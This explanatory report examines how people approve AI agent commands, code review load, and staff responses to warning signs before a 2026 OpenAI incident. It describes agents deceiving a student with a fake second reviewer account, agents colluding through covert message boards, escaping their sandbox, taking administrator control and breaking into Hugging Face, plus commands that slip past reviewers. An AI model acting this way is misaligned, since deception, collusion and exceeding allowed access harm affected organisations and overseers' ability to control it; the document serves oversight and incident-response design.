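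The researcher first looks for an existing tool. The script would be unnecessary if the storage system could delete an experiment's files after a set time, but it has no such feature.

Next, the researcher writes a statement: "Deletes about 60 checkpoints from my three experiments. Installs nothing and contacts nothing." The line that installs the package contradicts this, so the researcher removes it, losing only a progress bar. They also notice that the script opens checkpoints with PyTorch's loading restriction turned off. The script needs only the dates, which the storage system already records, so it doesn't need to open the files. But the researcher misses the most serious fault because the search for names looks correct.

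The sandbox could stop the script at the next step. If the script's account can read only the three experiments' folders, the search of the wider folder fails with an error. A researcher in a hurry might respond by letting the account read the whole shared folder. That would be a mistake, but the account still could not delete any files.

The dry run then lists 212 checkpoints, although the figure in the statement was about 60. The other 152 belong to a colleague whose project has a similar name, and a live training run would restart from one of them if it crashed. The researcher should stop here and correct the search. But if they look only at the first page of the list, which happens to show their own files, they may still send the request for approval.

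An approver from the researcher's own team might recognise the project name and approve the deletion. The owner of the shared folder is more likely to see that the list includes a colleague's work and refuse. If the owner also approves, the last protection is to move the files to a holding folder for two weeks before deleting them. The colleague then has time to notice the missing checkpoints and get them back, as long as the live run doesn't crash first.

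After the researcher corrects it, the script names the three folders, opens no checkpoints and installs nothing. The account it runs under can move files out of those folders but cannot empty the holding folder. The researcher does another dry run, which lists 60 checkpoints, and asks for approval again because the earlier approval was for different code.

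## How well people catch dangerous commands before approving them

Many procedures depend on a person reading a request and approving or refusing it. Coding agents have long used the same safeguard on a smaller scale, showing the operator a command and waiting for approval before running it. This works only if the operator notices the rare command that should not run, and evidence from 2026 suggests that operators often miss it.

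### A browser game about approving commands

Alex Wauters built a short browser game in which the player supervises a coding agent and approves or denies its commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, while others would wipe the machine or expose stored passwords. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which Wauters updated on scalex.dev in August 2026, covers about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player approved about one in three dangerous commands.

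The miss rate depended heavily on the type of command. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went outside the task, for example to read login details. The rates for the other two types were 23.8% and 33.4%, so players probably approved a little under a third of all dangerous commands.

Players missed the command "npm run analyze" most often, 64.7% of the time. It looks like a routine tool, but it runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed the script's code just above the approval prompt. Players missed this command and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that tried to send data out. Approval prompts should therefore show the code that will run as well as its name, though this helps only if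 the approver reads it.

Some players avoided approving dangerous commands by refusing almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

These rates do not apply directly to real work. The players had chosen to play, knew that threats were present, and saw dangerous commands about a third of the time, which should have made them more alert than an operator on an ordinary day. On the other hand, they were rushed by a timer and had little context for judging ambiguous commands. The game is therefore better evidence of which dangerous commands look harmless than of how many an operator would approve.

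### Approvals at work

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the high rates don't show that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some requests, although people also reject plans as a matter of taste. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system.

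Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that screens actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

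The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it made automatic screening the default. But even if operators at work were three times as likely as these testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

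Users do object to an agent's work in real sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. Pushback includes corrections and reports that something didn't work, so these figures measure dissatisfaction more than alertness to danger, and users may not object to a command that does its job but also leaks a password.

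The same developers let many security weaknesses through. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that users kept, an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per line as in code that people wrote themselves. Early adopters who volunteer their records may not be typical, but they are probably at least as interested in how agents work as other users. The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

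When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, each change gets less review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed code changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

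The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled most of the extra changes by approving them without comment. Meanwhile, the share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that not every defect or incident leads to a reversal.

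### Why careful people approve dangerous commands

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Players of the browser game also missed more threats towards the end of a session, though Wauters points out that they may have rushed because time was running out.

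Automation bias, the tendency to trust automation too much, affects even people who are not tired. They check less because they assume the machine is right. A reviewer who sees that an automated review has passed a change may treat this as a guarantee, as some developers do with passing tests.

Relying on AI can also erode the skills that checking requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' ability to read and debug code. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An approver who no longer reads code has little basis for a decision except trust. Accountability may counter this. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people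 checked more when they felt answerable for a decision, which is another argument for logging approvals by name.

Rarity alone also makes people more likely to miss dangerous items. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also describes a fourfold rise in misses in an artificial baggage-screening task, and adds that the effect extends to trained radiologists and airport security officers.

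*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that as targets become rarer, people become more willing to answer that nothing is there, so they decide sooner and look at fewer objects. They also raise fewer false alarms. This adjustment is usually reasonable, because a target is nearly always absent.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and giving people feedback, and this also increased false alarms. Planted test cases, covered in a later section, use a similar idea. Two-person authorisation may fail as paired searching did, because a second approver who also expects every request to be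 harmless may miss the same things as the first.

Rarity may affect people reading commands more or less than it affects people searching X-rays, because the tasks differ. A third of the commands in the browser game were dangerous, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. This may partly explain why the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the players missed about a third, although the two studies also used different people and different commands.

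### A calculation for 10,000 commands

Suppose an agent asks to run 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. A reviewer who misses 34% of dangerous commands will let 3.4 through on average. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of the 9,990 safe commands, that adds about 500 needless interruptions. The reviewer refuses about 506 commands in total, fewer than seven of which are dangerous.

Now add a sandbox that contains nine in ten of the dangerous commands that the reviewer misses. The expected number that still do harm is

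D × m × (1 − c) = 10 × 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.34

D is the number of dangerous commands, m is the share the reviewer misses, and c is the share of missed commands that the sandbox contains. The table also includes a reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers, and a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. Anthropic measured the two classifier rates in separate tests, several months apart.

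| Safeguard | Dangerous commands that do harm | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who misses 34% | 3.4 | About 500 |
| Reviewer who misses 86% | 8.6 | About 500 |
| Classifier | 1.1 | About 40 |
| Sandbox alone | 1.0 | None, but setting it up takes work |
| Sandbox and reviewer who misses 34% | 0.34 | About 500 |
| Sandbox and reviewer who misses 86% | 0.86 | About 500 |
| Sandbox and classifier | 0.11 | About 40 |

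On these assumptions, a sandbox alone prevents more harm than the better reviewer does. Adding that reviewer to the sandbox prevents another 0.66 harmful commands, with about 760 needless interruptions for each one prevented. Someone also has to read all 10,000 commands, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

The combined figures assume that the sandbox is no more likely to fail on commands the reviewer misses than on others. But the same command may get past both. For example, a command that sends data to an approved server with a valid password can look normal to a reviewer and comply with the sandbox's rules. In the worst case, the reviewer approves the one command that the sandbox cannot contain, so the review adds no protection.

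The calculation also gives every harmful command the same weight. Losing a folder of graphs is much less serious than losing the only copy of a checkpoint, so having a person review a few high-risk commands may be worthwhile even if reviewing all 10,000 is a waste of time.

### Whether people should still review code

Code review raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a single change may contain hundreds of lines. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should take over most of it. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and earlier research at Microsoft concluded that it seldom finds deep logic faults. Agents can read the whole program and run its tests, and they don't get tired.

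Monperrus thinks that having agents write code while requiring people to review it is a dead end. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so people approve it as a formality. As agents write more, the queue grows and each change gets less attention. He and colleagues found a similar pattern at the company they studied, except that it let automation take over instead of letting the queue grow.

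Anthropic's experiment also supports Monperrus. The testers were nearly useless as a general backstop, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Combining both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, automated reviewers do worse on harder cases. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which the miss rate was 81%. This second-hand account of deliberately difficult cases is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it suggests that the 89% figure depends on the danger being clear.

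A reviewing model may also miss the same defects as the model that wrote the code. Monperrus acknowledges this objection. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and training them to report uncertainty. This should help, but models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

Bodkin and colleagues agree that approving code without understanding it is meaningless, but they want people to understand more rather than approve less. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, the company would pause any release that depends on that work. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). This is still only a proposal, and staff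 might cram for an audit, though audits would come at short notice and include follow-up questions to make this harder.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, so the two positions differ only on whether somebody must understand all the other changes. Monperrus is right that nobody needs to understand a script that plots results in a sandbox. But Bodkin and colleagues have the better case for code that trains a model, because whoever has to repair a corrupted run needs to know how the code works, and an AI's approval does not give them that knowledge.

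### A harmful change that people refused

People can still catch what automated safeguards miss. In July 2026, during the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests mentioned earlier, an agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to myNetwork, a public open-source program. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says a human maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the program, rejected the change.

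Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had noticed the change first while looking for projects to contribute to, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. He posted a public warning about it. The agent replied that the code was harmless, and a second account, also created by the agent, claimed to have independently reviewed the code and found it useful.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and closed the request.

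Unlike an operator on their fiftieth prompt, Demir had only one suspicious change to review and time to investigate it. He could also test the code instead of arguing about how it looked. He used AI as a tool but made the decision himself. The second account shows why a review system should verify who its reviewers are.

One success is too few to estimate a catch rate, and this one depended on a student happening to look at the right project. AISI said the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its own staff learned of the activity on 28 July, about three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They ended the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, and stricter limits on internet access.

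### Giving people fewer decisions

Human attention is best used on a small number of decisions with serious consequences, and many developers would welcome this approach. In a survey of 21 software engineers reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 11 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen of the 21 still worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

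A developer can start by counting how many requests each approver receives in a day. If there are too many to read, a sandbox or a classifier should handle the routine commands, because asking approvers to concentrate harder does not address their fatigue or the rarity of dangerous commands. Requests to delete shared data, change training code or copy weights should still go to a person.

With so few requests, the approver can write a sentence on what each action will do before approving it, as operators should before running a script. This takes a minute each time, which is reasonable for five commands but not for 10,000. If the sentences start to repeat the wording of the requests, the approver has probably gone back to approving out of habit.

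Automated screening also needs to be backed by limits on what agents can access. Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

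## Warning signs that staff saw but did not act on: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs three times in the previous seven weeks. The work continued after the first two, and the tests stopped for about two days after the third.

Most public information about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August, the company published a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It described each staff decision in only a sentence or two and gave almost no reasons. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. No outsider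 has published a review of what staff decided in May and June.

The table counts the days from 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using an unofficial message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unknown, but training and testing continued | 46 before |
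| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator access to a server | They took the server offline and rebuilt it | 6 before |
| 7 July | Responders had fixed the faults they knew about | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 4 before |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | 5–6 after |
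| 19 July | A new alert pointed to a test | Responders began stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face | 9 after |

### A sighting in late May

The trouble began with setup mistakes. According to Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, OpenAI employees described two of them at a security conference in August. One training task required online files, but the agent had no internet access. For another, staff had forgotten to upload a file. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal server asking whether another agent could supply it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unintended message board.

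About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether it told anyone. The team may have assumed that both behaviours were permitted. OpenAI allows internet access for some research tasks but not others, and it trains some agents to work together, so neither behaviour looks wrong to someone who doesn't know the run's settings. But the team could have asked whoever was responsible for the run to check the settings, which would have taken a few minutes.

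Waiting made the problem harder to fix because OpenAI was still training the model that later did most of the damage. This was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and part of its training took place while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Repairing the server later would not change what the model had already learned. If staff had paused training in May, they could have gone back to a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier, at a much lower cost than in July.

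### The decision not to stop the test

On 27 June, 32 days after the first sighting, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

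OpenAI has not explained this advice. The test was a hacking exercise, so the responders may have thought the hacking was part of it. They had also traced the alert to the test, which ruled out an outside intruder. But that did not show how far the activity had spread, and they had already seen it spread beyond the exercise.

According to OpenAI's reconstructed timeline, agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before the alert. Staff discovered this only on 5 July. If they had stopped the test and inspected the server on 27 June, they might have found the agents' administrator accounts eight days earlier. Stopping the test would have left some computing time unused and delayed one set of results.

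It is also unclear who made the decision. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else, perhaps the team running the test, could still have stopped it. If that team took the advice as a ruling while the on-call staff meant it only as an opinion, nobody may have actually decided to continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run.

### A repair in hours and a restart in two days

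Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents made the server unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED pointed out in August that the company had not explained why this took until the next day. Responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, meaning that someone or something had gained full control of the server software. This time they quickly took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the time OpenAI's timeline gives for the security incident. That day they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

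Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about it. The responders had repaired what they knew was broken, and rebuilding the server wiped the messages only as a side effect. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED could not establish why employees who knew had apparently not told Stuckey or the other executives in charge. An OpenAI spokesperson replied only that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and that it was working on better coordination.

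Without that information, the leaders had reason to see the compromise as a software flaw that a repair would fix. If they had known that agents had been sharing what they learned for almost two months, they would have had good reason to expect another attempt and to watch the restarted tests closely. This might not have been enough, because the agents left their new messages in a different form, which a search for the old kind could have missed. But the break-in came four days after the restart, which was long enough for someone to read a sample of the agents' records.

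A slower restart would also have given staff time to review the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the break-in were among those 198. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful for measuring progress, but staff could have left them out of the first runs after the repair, or told the agents that giving up was acceptable.

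### One credential for many jobs

Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential to download software packages from the server, so operators didn't need to create a new one for every job. The shared credential also gave agents access to the same server even when OpenAI intended to keep their tests separate. The agents could leave and read messages there without exploiting any flaw, so an alarm designed to detect break-ins would not have gone off. In late June, agents used the credential as the starting point for gaining administrator access.

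Shared credentials make an investigation harder too. Like shared accounts, they make actions harder to trace in the logs, and responders can't cancel one test's credential without cutting off every other job that uses it. OpenAI has not said whether either problem slowed its staff down. However, if the test had had its own credential on 27 June, staff could have cancelled it instead of having to either do nothing or stop the whole run.

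The responders removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different flaw. The shared credential therefore explains how the message board began better than it explains the break-in at Hugging Face. It was also the easiest weakness to find in advance, because noticing that many jobs use one login does not require finding a software flaw.

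### Connecting the two incidents

OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that "an autonomous AI agent system" had hacked it, according to a Reuters report that Republic World published as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about its own data. Eleven days before the announcement, OpenAI's responders had found that their own agents had taken over a server, and the tests were running again. Someone who knew about both incidents should at least have asked whether the agents that hacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The staff who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the server takeover.

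At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems that led it to connect its tests to the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, such as passwords and access keys. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. The break-in had ended seven days earlier, and Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July. If OpenAI had checked its tests that day, it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could probably have kept its own secrets safe.

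Shutting everything down took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using that family of models had stopped, but they later found another checkpoint from the family still handling a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. An up-to-date list of every internal model and where it was running would have helped them find it sooner.

### Warnings to executives about monitoring

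Two employees had told executives about a related weakness months before the break-in. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that they had warned by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and no further security measures followed, according to DT Next's copy of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The reporters saw the messages. The article does not name the executives who replied, but it cites employees as saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security.

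Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". None of the remarks in the article address the emails directly. The *Times* discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this is a weak reason to doubt messages that its reporters had read.

The employees were right about the gap. OpenAI had software that monitored models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped, but the team that saw the message board in May could have given far more notice without new software.

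When asked about earlier staff complaints of lax security, OpenAI's Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Her reply was about spending, but the two employees had complained that tests went ahead without enough monitoring.

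### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI's early statements revealed little about how much its staff had seen. In July, three people told Reuters that before the break-in, an agent had left notes in the company's infrastructure with instructions for escaping its constraints. A spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the break-in.

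At the conference on 5 August, OpenAI's researchers said that the agents' first message had gone undetected and that safety staff had shut down the message board in early July, as Eastland reported. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the May sighting and the June alert, and explained that the repair had cleared the messages only by accident. The investigation was not finished in early August, so the researchers may not have known this. But the first account made the incident look like a failure of detection, when several employees had detected the agents' behaviour.

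There may have been another warning sign outside the company. From May, OpenAI agents used a German website for programmers as a message board, in an episode unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI officials learned of it some weeks before it became public in September, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew before the break-in. Part of the evidence is that visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on the site just before the agents' activity stopped. These visits are evidence that someone looked at the site, but not of what they understood or whom they told. Reuters' sources also said that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers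 had discouraged investigation.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Staff had to pick out the important alerts from other work, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges the benefit of hindsight in both its technical report and its summary, but is inconsistent about whether an earlier response was only possible or was the right one. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have". The summary also states that weaknesses in escalation, which means passing an anomaly to someone with the duty and power to act on it, contributed to the incident.

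The evidence better supports the admission in the summary. Hindsight is a fair defence of the team in May, which may have seen only a few odd messages, but it does little to justify the restart on 7 July, when responders already knew that agents had taken over a server. The models' ability to carry out this kind of attack was not a complete surprise either. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already indicated that leading models could do so. Brockman has since said that OpenAI underestimated its own models' skills (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

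OpenAI also suggests that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible for the message board. Security responders look for intruders and stolen data, and might leave agents' notes to each other to researchers, who might find them interesting without seeing a security problem. But unauthorised internet access is a familiar kind of security incident, and the team also saw that in May.

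Others blame pressure to move quickly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well, and that this explained the incidents at both companies. Toner is not a neutral observer, because she supported the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, but the executives' reported answer to the two employees supports her claim. The later decisions are harder to connect to a deadline. The model behind most of the break-in was not intended for release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, took part in the same tests. The quick restart could reflect haste or a sincere belief that the repair had worked. Pressure probably did more harm earlier, when it led OpenAI to run the tests without monitoring software and rely on employees to notice and report problems.

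Unclear ownership best explains why staff did not act. Two groups of staff saw the message board 32 days apart, and the leaders who handled the compromise in July still did not know about the board. Not knowing whose job it was could easily have stopped someone from sending the security chief a short message, whereas a tight deadline or an unfamiliar kind of behaviour would not have. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who decides whether to pause it, which also suggests that ownership was unclear.

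The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because OpenAI both chose the remedies and wrote the account of what went wrong. The company could settle much of the question by publishing what the team did after it saw the behaviour in May. If the team reported it and a manager did not act on the report, pressure or poor judgement would be the better explanation. If the team told nobody, OpenAI would need to find out whether the team's members thought the behaviour was harmless or did not know whom to tell.

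## Rules for reporting anomalies and stopping a run

At OpenAI, tests continued after warning signs. To prevent this, a developer needs rules on what staff must report, whom they must tell and when they must stop a run. The rules also have to overcome the usual reasons people stay silent, which researchers have studied in other settings for decades.

### Why people stay silent

People take cues from those around them. In an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room through a vent while students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported it. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored the smoke, only one in ten did. The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and somebody reported the smoke in only three groups. If each of those students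 had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Students who stayed in their seats later explained the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They had seen the others sitting calmly and decided that nothing was wrong, though the others may have been doing the same.

This can easily happen at an AI developer, where dozens of colleagues may read the same dashboard or chat channel. If someone posts a strange output and nobody replies, the rest may conclude that it is normal. The exact percentages do not carry over, because the students were strangers with no duty to watch for fires, whereas part of an operator's job is to notice trouble. A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others matters less when the danger is obvious, but an anomaly in a training run rarely looks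 dangerous at first.

People also stay silent because they do not think an event is worth reporting. The US health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General studied this in hospitals by finding cases of harm to patients and checking whether the hospitals had recorded them. Its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that reporting systems captured 14% of these cases.

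The latest figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which covers patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) says that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 cases of harm. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of the cases, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. TechTarget gives the remaining 35% as captured. This is higher than the earlier 14% partly because the newer study also counts harm found in other ways, most often by reading through medical records by hand.

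Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of the harm events that hospitals missed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded cases they were required to report to regulators.

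Nobody has counted the anomalies that staff at AI developers see, so the share they report is unknown and could differ from the 35%. The reason for the gap applies to developers better than the figure does, because an agent on the internet looks harmless to someone who assumes that the run allows it. Developers also have an advantage over hospitals, because their computers log most of what a model does and software can search those logs for events that people didn't report.

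Fear of blame is harder to measure, since people who are afraid rarely say so in a survey. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, compared eight hospital units and expected the best-led ones to have fewer drug errors. Those units had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to treat few reports as proof of safety.

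Staff at AI developers also have reasons to be afraid of reporting anomalies, since their jobs pay very well and a report may delay a launch. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that, according to an organiser of a 2024 open letter on safety, several OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. The letter is only weak evidence about everyday reports, however, because publicly criticising an employer is riskier than reporting a wrong setting.

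### A reporting procedure

The developer first writes down what staff must report. The list should describe what an operator can see, because "report anything unsafe" leaves each person to decide what is unsafe. A first version might look like this.

| What someone notices | When to report it | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| An agent or script reaches a system or network outside its written limits | At once | At once |
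| The scoring code receives something it should not, such as the model's reasoning | At once | At once, for the affected tasks |
| Scores jump for no known reason | During the same shift | If nobody can explain it within the time limit |
| The model develops an odd habit, such as writing notes to someone | During the same shift | If nobody can explain it within the time limit |
| The operator finds their own mistake in a setting | At once | If the run is still using that setting |

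Staff should also report doubtful cases. A simple rule is to report anything they cannot explain after ten minutes of looking. They do not have to show that it is harmful, and they should report it even if a colleague believes somebody already has, because duplicate reports take only a minute to merge.

All reports should go through one channel. If staff have to choose between the security, safety and research teams, they may choose wrongly or put off choosing, and each team will see only part of the pattern. The channel gives each report a number so that staff can link later sightings to it. It should also accept anonymous reports and let its owner ask the reporter questions.

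Every report then needs a named owner who is on duty at the time. A team cannot be the owner, because its members may fail to act, like the students in the smoke-filled room who were less likely to report the smoke when others were present. The owner can hand a report on only when someone else has accepted it. A manager can check this by asking two people who owns the oldest open report; if their answers differ, the report has no owner.

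A time limit stops a report from waiting indefinitely. For a severe anomaly, the owner might have 15 minutes to acknowledge the report and another 30 to explain what happened. A doubtful anomaly can wait until the next working day. If the owner misses the limit, the system should automatically send the report to someone more senior.

If the owner still has no explanation, staff follow the stop rule, a condition fixed in advance under which they must pause the run. Fixing it in advance matters because the people on duty can see exactly what an idle run costs, while the harm from continuing is only a possibility. They may also have to decide at night, when the run's owner is asleep.

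Any operator should be able to halt a run without asking permission. The researchers who accidentally trained GPT-2 with a reversed reward wanted even the people labelling its text to have this power. Operators need a command that saves a checkpoint, keeps the logs and stops the job, and they should practise using it. Someone who did not decide to launch the run should have to approve any restart. An operator could abuse this power, but the company can restart a run that was halted needlessly, and the log will show who halted it.

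Afterwards, the owner tells the reporter what the anomaly was and what has changed, even if it was harmless. People who hear nothing tend to conclude that nobody reads the reports.

Finally, staff review what happened without blaming anyone for an honest error. They identify which check failed to catch the mistake and assign one person to fix that check. The company should put the limits of this protection in writing. Someone who chose the wrong file by mistake should not be punished, but someone who hid the mistake, or switched off a check to save time after a warning, may be.

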